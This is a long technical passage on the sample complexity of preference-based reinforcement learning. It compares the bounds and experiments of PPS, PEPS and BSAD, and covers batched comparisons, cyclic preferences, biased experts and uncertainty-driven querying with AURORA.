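The totals in the third column are more than enough. An exact binomial calculation shows that 9 repetitions per cell are enough at 90% accuracy and 33 at 75%, for totals of 81 and 297. The last column applies the early-stopping rule for a single pair to each cell. Even these figures are conservative, because they are calculated to get all 9 cells right when at most 5 affect the route from the start.

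At 75% accuracy, the formula requires 37 repetitions for a single cell and 55 for each of nine cells. The number per cell grows slowly because δ enters only through a logarithm, so most of the increase in the total comes from having nine questions to settle instead of one.

Steps are counted separately from comparisons. Making one comparison in each of the 9 cells takes 72 steps if the simulator can start in any cell, and 108 if every run has to start in the top-left corner. With 55 comparisons per cell, the totals are 3,960 and 5,940 steps.

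The totals are far higher if the oracle's accuracy falls as the gap shrinks. For example, suppose the oracle follows the Bradley–Terry model, returns are scaled to at most 1, and ε = 0.1, so the learner can lose 0.02 in each of up to 5 cells. When two moves differ by 0.02, this oracle picks the better one with a probability of only 0.505. The formula then gives about 136,000 repetitions per cell, or 1.2 million in total. A learner that can stop early would need far fewer in cells with larger gaps. Still, the increase from 495 to 1.2 million shows that an expert's accuracy on near-ties can matter much more than the size of the task.

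### Finding states without a simulator

A robot or a patient can't start in an arbitrary state, so every run begins in the starting state and the learner has to reach the state whose actions it wants to compare. Xu and colleagues' second method, PEPS (Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search), does this with an artificial reward for each target state, which is 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else. The expected total of this reward equals the probability of reaching the target, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises it learns to reach the target as often as possible. The artificial reward contains no information about what the expert wants, and using it requires no comparisons.

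PEPS goes through the states from the last step to the first, as PPS does. For each target state, it does the following:

1. It runs EULER, an algorithm for small tasks with visible rewards, on the artificial reward.
2. When a run reaches the target, it takes the first of the two actions that the dueling method wants to compare, and then follows the recorded policy to the end.
3. The next time a run reaches the target, it does the same with the second action, asks the oracle to compare the two runs, and passes on the answer.
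4. It stops after a fixed number of runs, N₀, or earlier if the duel has finished, and records the winner.

Xu and colleagues prove two guarantees for this method, each with a different rule for ending a duel. In the first, each duel stops once it is accurate to within order ε/H, as in PPS, and the number of comparisons is again of order H²SA/ε². The number of steps is much larger, because a duel needs order H²A/ε² visits to its state, and the learner may be able to reach that state in only about one run in 2S/ε. N₀ is therefore of order H²SA/ε³. With S target states and H steps per run, the total is of order H³S²A/ε³ steps.

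The second version never stops a duel early and uses all N₀ runs for every state, so states that are harder to reach get fewer comparisons and a looser tolerance. Let μ be a state's reachability, the highest probability of reaching it under any policy. In the proof, each state can have a tolerance of order ε/√(μSH), which takes order μHSA/ε² visits to achieve. The state receives about μN₀ visits, so μ cancels and N₀ of order HSA/ε² is enough for every state. The total is order H²S²A/ε² steps and at most order HS²A/ε² comparisons.

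The table leaves out logarithms. In both versions of PEPS, the second term in the step count is for learning to reach the targets.

| Method | Where runs start | Comparisons | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPS | Any state | H²SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| PEPS, duels stop at a target accuracy | Starting state | H²SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε |
| PEPS, duels use every run | Starting state | HS²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε |
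| Lower limit for any method | Starting state | SA/ε² | HSA/ε² |

Going by the leading terms alone, the second version, which uses every run, needs S/H times as many comparisons and reduces the steps by a factor of H/ε. For a task with 20 states, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, that means 4 times the comparisons and one fiftieth of the steps. The full bounds give a much smaller reduction in steps at this size, because both include a large term for learning to reach the targets. Ignoring A, constants and logarithms, that term is 200 million, while the other terms are 50 million in the first version and 1 million in the second. The second version therefore takes only about a fifth fewer steps, while still needing 4 times as many comparisons. At ε = 0.01, it reduces the steps by a factor of about 25. These figures are upper bounds with unknown constants, so they can't be used to predict how many steps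 a real run of either version would take.

The second version also requires more of the oracle, because its dueling method has to work without a preset accuracy. Yue and Joachims's Beat the Mean can do this if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. A two-phase variant of PEPS avoids this restriction. It first learns how to reach each state and estimates how reachable that state is. It then uses the estimate to set the tolerance of each duel, so any dueling method will work.

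Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call strong stochastic transitivity a potentially strong assumption. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists dependence on such assumptions and high sample complexity among the main limits of PEPS. Transitivity isn't a problem for duels in the grid, because each cell has only two actions and a cycle needs at least three.

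### What hard-to-reach states cost

PEPS gives no guarantee for states with a reachability below ε/2S. Because returns are at most 1, a wrong choice in such a state lowers the expected return by at most ε/2S, and wrong choices in all S states together lower it by at most ε/2. This leaves ε/2 for errors from the duels in the other states. Earlier work on exploration that Xu and colleagues discuss instead assumed a minimum reachability for every state.

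For 20 states and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 1 in 400. Even with the best possible route to a state just above this threshold, one comparison there takes 800 runs on average, because each comparison requires reaching the state twice.

Every cell in the grid has a reachability of 1. Suppose instead that moves sometimes slipped, and the learner could reach one cell in only 1 run out of 50. With an oracle that is right 75% of the time, the 55 comparisons for that cell would need 110 arrivals. That would take about 5,500 runs and 33,000 steps, compared with 660 steps for a cell that the learner can always reach. The oracle would still answer 55 questions.

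A learner can also use fewer comparisons in a cell that is hard to reach, because a mistake there matters less. In the second version of PEPS, a cell with a reachability of 1/50 has an error tolerance about 7 times that of a cell that is always reachable, and needs one fiftieth of the comparisons. Poor reachability therefore mainly increases the number of steps. It increases the number of comparisons only if the learner requires the same accuracy everywhere, or keeps requesting comparisons in easily reached states while it tries to reach a rare one.

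### Tests on small simulated tasks

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS on two tasks. The first was a 4 by 4 grid with the same moves as the running example, but three randomly chosen cells each gave a reward of 1/3, and the maximum total reward was 2/3. The second had 20 states, 4 at each of 5 steps, with random transitions and rewards.

The budgets ranged from 2 to 8 runs per non-terminal state. Each comparison uses two runs, so each state got 1 to 4 comparisons. The grid has 15 cells besides the goal, so this makes 30 to 120 runs and 15 to 60 comparisons in total.

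A simulated Bradley–Terry oracle answered the comparisons, using the difference in reward divided by a noise setting c. At c = 0.001 it was almost always right, except that it answered ties at random. At c = 1 it was right only 58% of the time in the grid when the total rewards differed by 1/3, and 66% when they differed by 2/3.

The two baselines were DPS, by Novoseller and colleagues, and EPMC, by Wirth and Fürnkranz. DPS estimates rewards from the answers, while EPMC uses preferences to simulate action values. Both methods are designed to limit losses during learning, so Xu and colleagues ran them until the budget ran out and then evaluated each method's current best policy. They repeated each experiment 32 times.

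In the grid with c = 0.001, PEPS found an exactly optimal policy almost every time. With c = 1, the results of all three methods varied widely. In the random task, PEPS beat both baselines by more than two standard deviations, and EPMC barely improved as the budget grew. In additional tests with an oracle whose accuracy in the grid was never above 51%, PEPS did about as well as the baselines in the grid but still did better in the random task.

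The grid results roughly match the arithmetic. With an almost perfect oracle, 9 well-placed comparisons are enough for a learner that knows the map, and the smallest budget was 15. With an oracle that is right 58% of the time, the repetition formula gives about 4,500 comparisons for 99% confidence in all 9 cells, which is 75 times the largest budget. The random task is better evidence for the method. Xu and colleagues suggest that PEPS did better because the baselines need good value estimates before they can explore efficiently, and so explored almost at random.

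Tuning may explain part of the advantage, however. Xu and colleagues searched up to 108 combinations of four settings for PEPS but left both baselines at their defaults. They also tested a simplified PEPS that divided a fixed budget equally among the states and replaced EULER with Q-learning, a common algorithm that is faster to compute. The guarantees don't cover this version.

The tests used at most 4 comparisons per state on average, so they provide little evidence of how many a user would need for a 99% guarantee. They also covered only two small tasks, which can't establish how that number grows with S or A. There is slightly more evidence about the horizon, because the final shortfall in an additional test grew almost in proportion to H, consistent with the bound. The comparisons came from a simulated oracle whose errors were independent and followed a known formula, so the tests can't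 show how PEPS would perform with a human expert who gets tired or has a persistent misconception about a state.

### Later bounds on states and horizon

The H² gap between PPS and the lower bound still appears to be open for learners that don't fit a reward. Researchers have closed it for learners that observe rewards. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives SAH³/ε² runs as both necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. This is equivalent to SA/ε² under different conventions. The survey's formula applies to returns of up to H and counts S states at each step. Scaling returns to at most 1 removes a factor of H², and counting the states at all steps together absorbs the remaining H.

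If transitions are the same at every step, a longer horizon may not require more runs. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reduced the dependence on H to a logarithm and conjectured that even this was unnecessary. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) describes later algorithms that removed it completely, though the first of them had a sample complexity exponential in S.

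These improvements may not carry over to comparisons. A learner that sees rewards can use the fact that a return that never exceeds 1 can't vary much at every step of a long task. But when two options are close, a Bradley–Terry oracle's answer is nearly random at every step, even if the task itself has no randomness.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) proves a bound for BSAD, a backward method that uses no reward model and adds adaptive stopping. The bound is linear in S but also grows with A³ and H³.

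Other tabular bounds reduce the dependence on H by fitting a reward. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives a bound of order H²S²A²/ε² comparisons when each reward can be as large as 1. If ε is instead measured as a fraction of the largest possible return, H cancels and the bound becomes S²A²/ε². This is below PPS's bound of H²SA/ε² only when SA is smaller than H². The oracle also makes a different kind of comparison, because it considers only the immediate rewards of two actions and ignores what happens afterwards.

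Zhan and colleagues collect all their runs before asking the expert anything. Their bound on the number of answers depends on d, the number of features that determine the reward, and not on the number of states. Ignoring the horizon and some constants, it grows with d²/ε². In a table with one feature for each state-action pair, d equals SA, so the bound is again S²A²/ε². It is smaller when a few features are enough to describe what the expert cares about.

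*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set of earlier comparisons and keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. If the earlier comparisons help little, the leading term of its bound is of order S²AH³/ε² new comparisons. With returns scaled to at most 1, this becomes HS²A/ε², the same form as the second version of PEPS. The term is proportional to the probability that a policy learned from the earlier comparisons alone would miss the target, so good existing data can replace many new comparisons.

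Matching upper and lower bounds are known for state-by-state comparisons when the goal is to keep losses low during learning. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, the learner compares two of K actions in each state it visits, and the pair it chooses can affect the next state. Every run counts towards the total loss, including runs made to gather information. If the learner knows the transitions, the best achievable total loss over T runs is of order (H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing the average loss per run to ε takes order H³SK/ε³ runs, or H times fewer if the chosen pair doesn't affect the next state. The proof of the lower bound uses a task in which the most informative comparisons lead to bad states for the rest of the run. PEPS can make such comparisons without a penalty because its guarantee covers only the policy it returns at the end.

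## When comparisons point to the wrong policy

The counts in the last two sections assume that the better of two options wins more than half of its comparisons, so repeating a question helps the learner. But if an expert prefers the worse of two moves 60% of the time, 231 repetitions give the learner 99% confidence in the wrong move. Luck in the outcomes or bias in the experts can make the worse option win most comparisons. Preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and then there may be no best policy.

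### Luck in single runs

Suppose that a risky action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0.9 otherwise, while a safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action's average reward is 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 1.81, so the action gap is 0.81. An oracle that compares one run of each action and always picks the one with the higher reward will pick the safe action 90% of the time. After 15 such comparisons, the chance that a majority favours the risky action is about 1 in 30,000.

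Zhang and colleagues use a small task of this kind to motivate their method, BSAD. The task breaks the assumption behind PPS and PEPS, so both methods would record the sure action and then use that wrong choice in every duel at earlier steps.

One bit records which run was better but not by how much. A less reliable oracle can do better because its errors depend on the size of the difference. A Bradley–Terry oracle that judges outcomes picks the risky action almost every time it pays 10. When the risky action pays 0.9, only 0.1 less than the alternative, the oracle still picks it 47.5% of the time. Overall, the risky action wins about 53% of comparisons, so repeating the comparison eventually identifies it as the better choice. If every payoff were ten times larger, the same oracle would err less and the risky action would win only 34%.

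Under the linear link function from the first section, the average probability of winning depends only on the average difference in return, so luck can't make the action with the lower average return win more often. An oracle that judged decisions by regret would also choose the risky action, but few learners can check which kind of oracle they have.

### Comparing batches of runs

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to show the oracle M runs of each action and ask which batch has the higher average. In the example, a single payoff of 10 is enough to win as long as M is below 91, because it exceeds the sure payoff by 9 while each ordinary result falls short by only 0.1. The risky action therefore wins with probability

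1 − 0.9^M

The table shows what this does to the number of questions for 99% confidence, using the repetition formula ln(1/δ)/(2γ²).

| Runs per side (M) | Chance that the better action wins | Questions from the formula | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Majority picks the wrong action | – |
| 4 | 34% | Majority picks the wrong action | – |
| 7 | 52% | 4,889 | 68,446 |
| 10 | 65% | 101 | 2,020 |
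| 20 | 88% | 17 | 680 |
| 30 | 96% | 11 | 660 |

The formula overestimates the number of questions needed when answers are reliable. An exact calculation gives 7 questions and 280 runs for M = 20, and 3 questions and 180 runs for M = 30. With 44 runs per side, one question gives more than 99% confidence and uses 88 runs. Larger batches reduce both the questions and the runs needed here, until one question is enough.

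For the general case, let D be the largest possible return and Δ the action gap. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the worse action's batch has the higher average:

P(worse batch wins) ≤ e^(−MΔ²/(2D²))

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a batch size of order D²/Δ² makes the best action a Condorcet winner in every state. Their proof uses M = 8D²/Δ², which limits the chance of a wrong answer to e^−4, or about 2%. In the example, this would be 1,220 runs per side, although 7 are enough for the best action to win more than half of its comparisons. The bound is larger because it has to hold for every distribution of payoffs with the same range and gap, and most of them need more runs than this one.

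Choosing M is hard in practice because D and Δ depend on the reward, which the learner can't see. The learner also gets no sign that a batch is too small. With single runs, the sure action wins by a margin of 0.4, while at M = 20 the risky action wins by 0.38. A learner therefore becomes confident in the wrong action with single runs slightly sooner than it becomes confident in the right one with batches of 20. Doubling the batch and checking whether the winner changes is a partial safeguard at best, since M = 2 and M = 4 give the same wrong winner.

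The expert also has to do more to compare batches than single runs. Zhang and colleagues argue that moderate batches should not be much harder to judge, since people already compare policies this way, for instance by watching several drone flights and comparing success rates. They did not test this on people. In the example, the expert has to notice that one or two large payoffs outweigh about 18 slightly worse results. An expert who paired up the runs and counted wins would still choose the sure action.

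### How BSAD works

BSAD stands for Batched Sequential Action Dueling. Like PPS, it starts with the last step of the task and works backwards, with a duel between the actions in each state. Like PEPS, it needs no simulator that can start anywhere. For the step that it is currently solving, it repeats the following:

1. It begins a run in the starting state and chooses actions that lead towards states at the current step with few visits so far.
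2. In the state that it reaches, it takes the champion action on the first M visits and the challenger on the next M visits. After that one action, it follows the recorded policy to the end.
3. Once a state has had 2M visits, it shows the oracle both batches, starting from that state, and adds the answer to the state's table of wins.
4. When every state at the current step has a clear winner, it records the winners and moves one step back.

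The champion and challenger come from RUCB, the dueling method of Zoghi and colleagues. RUCB has no stopping rule of its own, so BSAD adds one. An action is a clear winner when

(share of questions it won) − √(ι/n) ≥ 1/2

against every other action, where n is the number of questions about that pair and ι is a constant c times the logarithm of SAHk/δ, with k the number of runs made at the current step. The margin is wide enough to hold for all states, pairs and times at once. This is what allows BSAD to check the rule after every answer and stop as soon as it holds.

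That safeguard requires extra comparisons even when the oracle makes no errors. If every answer favours the same action, the share is 1 and the rule holds only once n reaches 4ι. With 16 states, 2 actions, 6 steps, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 runs, this is about 67 questions per state at c = 1, and the proof needs a larger c. A learner that knew the oracle never erred and that chance did not affect the answers would need one question per state.

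PEPS explores one target state at a time, whereas BSAD explores all the states at the current step together. Each state has an artificial reward that starts at 1 and shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of visits. The learner uses this reward to update a score for each earlier state and action, including a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and always takes the action with the highest score. As the learner visits one state more often, that state's reward falls and the learner heads for others.

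BSAD never estimates transition probabilities. It stores the scores and a table of wins for each state, which takes memory of order SA², compared with S²A² for PEPS.

### What the bound says about runs and questions

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ up to a constant factor in δ, BSAD finds the exactly optimal policy. The number of runs is at most of order

SA³H³ · M log(1/δ) / (γ²p²)

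leaving out other logarithmic factors. Here γ is the smallest margin by which an optimal action beats a rival in a batch comparison, and p is the reachability of the state that is hardest to reach.

The factors A³ and H³ come from combining two bounds. The duel in one state needs on the order of A²M log(1/δ)/γ² visits, because the analysis allows for questions about every pair of actions. Each visit at step h takes up to SAh²/p² runs. Multiplying the two bounds gives A³, and summing h² over all the steps gives H³.

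If the batch size is of order D²/Δ², every answer is reliable and γ is a constant. The bound then becomes

SA³H³D² log(1/δ) / (Δ²p²)

so halving the action gap quadruples the runs. In contrast to the bounds for PPS and PEPS, no ε appears. A task with large gaps is cheap even though the learner insists on the best policy, while a task with a near-tie can cost far more than finding a near-optimal policy would. Two exactly tied actions would keep BSAD running forever, which is why the analysis assumes a unique best action in each state. A state that no policy can reach would also hold it up, so the analysis assumes that p is positive.

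These formulas count runs. Each run adds one visit to one state, and each question uses 2M visits to the same state, so the number of questions is at most the number of runs divided by 2M. With M of order D²/Δ², the action gap cancels and the bound on questions is of order SA³H³ log(1/δ)/p². With batching, smaller gaps therefore require more runs in the environment and more runs for the expert to review per answer, but they don't raise the bound on the number of questions.

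The number of questions the expert answers need not depend on the reachability term either. The term enters the count because BSAD keeps asking about states that already have a winner while it waits to visit the others. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the questions about each pair of actions, which implies that a version without those extra questions would need on the order of SHA² log(1/δ)/γ² in total, counting S states at each of H steps.

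Suppose the lottery from the example is in a state that the learner can reach in 1 run out of 50. With M = 20, the 7 questions need 280 visits, which take about 14,000 runs. The bound depends on p² rather than p, so the factor of 50 would become 2,500.

Some of the other factors look loose too. When the best action beats every rival by a fixed margin, a knockout tournament like that of Feige and colleagues needs only order A comparisons per state, compared with A² in the analysis of BSAD, but it requires the margin in advance, which RUCB does not. Zhang and colleagues also cite a reward-based method whose bound grows with A, while theirs grows with A³. They still conclude that learning from comparisons is "almost no harder" than learning from rewards. That is fair for the number of runs, up to these factors, but it depends on an oracle that ranks batch averages without error.

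The guarantee holds for any way of scoring a whole run, not just summing rewards, as long as one deterministic policy is optimal from every state. Without such a condition, a learner might have to try all A^H sequences of actions.

### The experiment with BSAD

Zhang and colleagues tested BSAD on a version of the lottery task with a top payoff of 10 and two copies of the state in which the learner has to choose. With batches of 2 and 4, BSAD settled on the worse policy. This is consistent with the formula 1 − 0.9^M, by which the better action wins only 19% of comparisons at M = 2 and 34% at M = 4. The better action first wins more than half of comparisons at M = 7, regardless of the size of the ordinary payoff, as long as it is between 0 and 1.

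With large enough batches, BSAD found the optimal policy. As the batch size M grew, the number of runs first fell because answers became more reliable, then rose because each question used more runs than it needed. BSAD also did better than a batched version of PEPS at every exploration length Zhang and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the stopping rule.

BSAD's learning curve nearly matched Q-learning's, even though Q-learning observed the rewards. With M = 20, BSAD would receive one bit for every 40 runs through a state, but that bit summarises 40 payoffs, because the simulated oracle computed the average payoff on each side of the comparison exactly. BSAD also outperformed two methods that fit a reward to the comparisons. It took 171 milliseconds per trial, while they took 4,614 and 5,898.

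The task is tiny, with two steps and a real choice only at the first. It was also built to show the effect of luck, so it suits a method that uses batches. The experiment confirms that small batches fail in the way the theory predicts, but it is little help in estimating how many questions BSAD would need in a task with more states or a human expert.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Luck can also produce cycles. Consider three policies whose returns are as follows:

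| Policy | Possible returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | Always 3 | 3.0 |
| Y | 4 with probability 0.6, 1 with probability 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Z | 5 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.6 | 3.2 |

An error-free oracle that compares single runs prefers Y to X 60% of the time and X to Z 60% of the time. It prefers Z to Y 64% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 · 0.4), because Z wins whenever it returns 5 and also when it returns 2 and Y returns 1. Each policy beats one of the other two and loses to the other. More comparisons would only make the estimates of these percentages more precise.

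Under a popular definition, one policy is better than another if its runs win more often than they lose. Fürnkranz and colleagues built a learning method on this definition, but Buffet and colleagues identify a basic flaw in it, which is that it does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

Batches resolve this particular cycle, because a hidden reward exists and large batches rank the policies by their averages, with Z first. They can't resolve a cycle in the preferences themselves. Suppose that an expert judges three routes on speed, comfort and safety, and prefers whichever of two routes is better on two of the three. The routes rank as follows:

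| Route | Speed | Comfort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A beats B on speed and comfort, B beats C on speed and safety, and C beats A on comfort and safety. The expert has made no mistake and nothing is random, so a thousand runs give the same answers as one. If the three columns instead represent three people, each with a consistent ranking, a majority vote produces the same cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

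No reward function fits such answers, so a learner needs another definition of a good policy. One candidate comes from game theory. Two players each choose a policy, and the player whose run the expert prefers wins. Buffet and colleagues describe a 2015 proposal by Gilbert and colleagues to use a Nash equilibrium of this game as the solution. The equilibrium is a random mixture of policies, chosen so that no rival beats the mixture more than half the time, and one always exists. For the three routes, the mixture picks each with probability one third.

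The mixture for X, Y and Z is less even. Each policy's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. These margins are 0.14 for X and 0.10 for both Y and Z, so X gets about 41% and the others about 29% each. The average return is then 3.0, while always choosing Z would return 3.2. In the earlier lottery, the sure action beats the risky one 90% of the time, so the equilibrium for single runs always takes the sure action and earns 1 instead of 1.81. The game-theoretic solution therefore works for conflicting preferences but handles luck poorly. When a hidden reward exists, the learner should compare batches of runs.

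### Markov decision contests

Most work on this game considers tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, and compares whole runs or final states. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that may continue indefinitely. Its model, called a Markov decision contest, replaces the reward with a preference margin. For any two state-action pairs, the margin is a number that is positive if the expert prefers the first, and swapping the two reverses its sign.

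To compare two policies, they work out how often each visits each state-action pair in the long run, then average the margin of a random visit from one over a random visit from the other. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero. Ordinary reward is the special case in which the margin is the difference between two rewards. Margins then add up, so the margin of a over c equals the margin of a over b plus that of b over c, which is impossible when preferences form a cycle.

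The expert in this model can ignore long-term consequences, because a margin compares two moments of behaviour and the long-run visit frequencies account for what follows. In the duels used by PPS and BSAD, however, the oracle has to see how each run turns out.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, even among policies that use the full history. This policy may have to choose actions at random, which is never necessary with an ordinary reward. The proof assumes that every deterministic policy eventually settles into the same set of states, which it keeps revisiting, wherever it starts.

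Solving the game exactly also takes less computation than listing every deterministic policy, of which there are already 2¹⁶ = 65,536 with 16 states and 2 actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead work with visit frequencies, which have to satisfy one linear balance equation per state. This gives a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with SA + S + 1 variables and 2SA + S + 1 constraints. For 16 states and 2 actions, that is 49 variables and 81 constraints.

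For larger tasks, they propose Hedged Policy Iteration. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions and repeats three operations:

1. It works out how often the current policy visits each state-action pair.
2. It scores each action by how much better or worse the resulting behaviour is than the policy's usual behaviour, according to the margins.
3. It multiplies each action's probability by e raised to a small multiple of that score, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

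In a cycle, the latest policy can keep chasing its own weaknesses, so the algorithm returns a policy whose visit frequencies are the average over all K rounds. The largest average margin that any rival can achieve against this policy is at most

4 · m · τ · √(ln A / K)

where m is the largest margin and τ measures how long policies take to settle into their long-run frequencies. (This result also rules out tasks that force policies into a fixed rhythm of states.) With m = 1/2, τ = 10 and 2 actions, guaranteeing a margin of at most 0.05 takes about 111,000 rounds.

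These are rounds of computation and involve no questions, because the algorithm already has all the margins. Obtaining the margins could take many answers. With 16 states and 2 actions, there are 32 state-action pairs and 496 ways to compare two of them. If a margin is the frequency of a preference minus one half, estimating one to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 answers by Hoeffding's inequality. Estimating all 496 this way would take more than 500,000, although a learner that concentrated on pairs relevant to good policies could presumably need far fewer. Colaço Carr and colleagues give no bound on the number of answers needed.

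The experiments used 13 simulated robot tasks, most with up to 2,048 steps. Of the 11 tasks with an ordinary reward, Hedged Policy Iteration learned significantly faster than SPPO, an earlier game-based method, on 6 and significantly slower on 1. It was also faster on both tasks with circular preferences. In one of these, a walking robot's high posture was preferred to speed, speed to stability, and stability to high posture, so under the best policy the robot divides its time equally between the three. The robot's behaviour moved towards that split during training.

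In a further test, the algorithms learned the preferences from 100,000 comparisons drawn from 500 recorded runs. The advantage over SPPO remained, with better results on 8 of the 11 reward tasks and worse results on 1. Colaço Carr and colleagues used the same number of comparisons throughout, so the test can't show how few would have been enough.

### Biased experts

An expert can also consistently prefer the wrong option, because of a misconception or because they care about something other than the intended goal. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) work out how much asking several experts can help when the total bias is limited.

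In their setting, the learner makes T runs. After each, it also makes a run with a fixed reference policy, and N experts each say which of the two they prefer. An ideal oracle would prefer the learner's run with probability p⋆, and a real expert prefers it with probability p. The deviation budget ω limits the sum of these differences for each expert:

Σ |p − p⋆| ≤ ω

with the sum over all T runs. The experts may deviate in different ways and at different times, as long as none exceeds the budget. An expert who is off by 0.01 on every one of 10,000 runs uses a budget of 100.

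Shi and colleagues measure the learner's total loss as its shortfall, over all the runs, in the probability of beating the reference policy under the ideal oracle. If the transitions are known, their algorithm limits the total loss to order

√(T/N) + ω

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the number of features that describe a run. The first term comes from random errors and shrinks as experts are added. The second comes from bias and doesn't shrink.

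For 10,000 runs and ω = 20, the two terms are equal at 25 experts. Adding experts reduces the bound noticeably up to that point and only a little after it. With ω = 100, the terms are already equal at one expert.

Dividing by T gives the average loss per run, which is of order 1/√(NT) + ω/T. The second term is the average bias. An expert who is always off by 0.01 therefore raises the average loss only slightly, but the learner can't count on getting it much below 0.01, however many runs it does. If the bias is small enough to ignore, reaching an average loss of ε takes order 1/(Nε²) runs. Each run produces N answers, so extra experts reduce the number of runs needed, but the total number of answers stays of order 1/ε².

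No algorithm can avoid the ω term. To prove this, Shi and colleagues use a task with two actions. Under the ideal oracle, one action beats the reference policy with probability 1/2 + ω/T (with ω/T capped at 1/4), and the other only ties with it. Every expert answers every question with a coin flip, which deviates from the ideal oracle by at most ω/T per run and so stays within the budget. The answers look the same whichever action is better, so the learner can only guess, however many experts it consults. With T = 10,000 and ω = 100, a wrong guess loses 0.01 per run, and the average total loss is 50 because the guess is wrong half the time.

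A learner that ignores the bias can do much worse. Shi and colleagues consider one that pools all the answers, fits them by least squares and explores as if errors were purely random. They construct a case in which this learner treats a distorted estimate as more accurate than it is and keeps acting on it, so its total loss is at least of order ω√T, or T if that is smaller. The better algorithm's bound with one expert is √T + ω. For ω = 10 and T = 10,000, ω√T is 1,000 and √T + ω is 110.

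Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons on which its plausible models disagree most, because a biased answer there would distort the estimate most. It fits a reward model to the weighted answers, but the lower limit applies to any learner, with or without a reward model.

When the transitions are unknown, the bound gains a term of order √(H²d³T), where d is the number of features that describe the transitions. More experts don't reduce this term, because they all judge the same pair of runs and provide no new information about where actions lead.

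The learner also has to supply a value for ω. If the true budget is larger than that value, the guarantee fails and only the trivial limit of T remains. Shi and colleagues suggest √(T/N), which does not worsen the order of the bound as long as the bias is that small. But the learner may not be able to tell from the answers alone whether it is, as in the example of the coin-flipping experts.

The measure of loss has the same problem with luck, because it depends on how often single runs beat the reference policy. If the reference policy takes the sure action in the lottery with payoffs ten times larger, then under the Bradley–Terry model the risky action beats it 34% of the time and the sure action ties with it at 50%. A learner that always took the sure action would have no loss by this measure, although its average return would be 10 instead of 18.1.

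The budget also counts every disagreement as an error relative to one ideal oracle. If a driving instructor values safety and a passenger values speed, neither is wrong, and the learner has to decide whose preferences count before it can treat either as biased. Shi and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Taking a majority vote can again produce the circle of routes A, B and C.

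## Asking only where the answer is uncertain

Neither PPS nor BSAD uses answers from one state to learn about another. If an expert dislikes puddles, both methods have to ask about every puddle separately, so the number of comparisons grows at least in proportion to the number of states. A learner can ask fewer questions if it assumes that preferences in different states follow a common pattern, and fewer still if it skips the question whenever earlier answers leave only one action that could be best.

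Sekhari and colleagues do both in AURORA, a method for tasks with one decision per round, and in AURORAE, which extends it to several decisions in a row. The learner starts with a set of candidate preference functions. For a state x and actions a and b, each function gives a number f(x, a, b) between −1 and 1, which is positive if a is better and changes sign if a and b swap places. The link function turns this number into the probability that the expert picks a. The candidates must be transitive within each state, and one of them must describe the expert correctly.

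None of this requires a reward function. But if the oracle follows a Bradley–Terry model, the natural candidates are differences between two rewards, so the learner is in effect fitting a reward model.

### How AURORA decides whether to ask

A regression method predicts the expert's preference before each answer and updates itself afterwards. In every round, AURORA uses these predictions as follows:

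1. It keeps the candidate functions that are close to the past predictions. A function survives if its squared differences from them, added up over all questions so far, come to at most β.
2. It lists the action that each surviving function ranks best in the current state.
3. If the list has only one action, it takes that action without asking.
4. Otherwise, it draws two actions from the list, asks the expert to compare them and passes the answer to the regression method.

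The allowance β is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no round eliminates the correct function. In that case, if the list contains only one action, that action is the best one.

Suppose that moving down instead of right saves a known amount of climbing, u, and avoids a known amount of mud, v. The expert's preference for down is θ₁u + θ₂v, with unknown weights. Say that earlier answers have narrowed θ₁ to between 0.4 and 0.6 and θ₂ to between 0.1 and 0.3. The learner now reaches two cells that it has never seen:

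| Climbing saved (u) | Mud avoided (v) | Preference for down | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.05 to 0.25 | Moves down without asking |
| 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.15 to 0.09 | Asks |

In the first cell the learner still doesn't know how strong the preference is, but every surviving function favours the same move.

When it does ask, AURORA at first draws both actions uniformly from the list. It also keeps a running total of how far the surviving functions disagree about the listed actions, which is an upper limit on its losses so far. Once this total reaches √(AT/β), where T is the number of rounds, it begins to favour actions that look good. If the candidates are reward differences, it draws an action whose predicted reward is g below the favourite's with probability

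1 / (A + γg), where γ = √(AT/β)

and the favourite gets the remaining probability. With 4 actions, γ = 100 and g = 0.2, this is about 4%.

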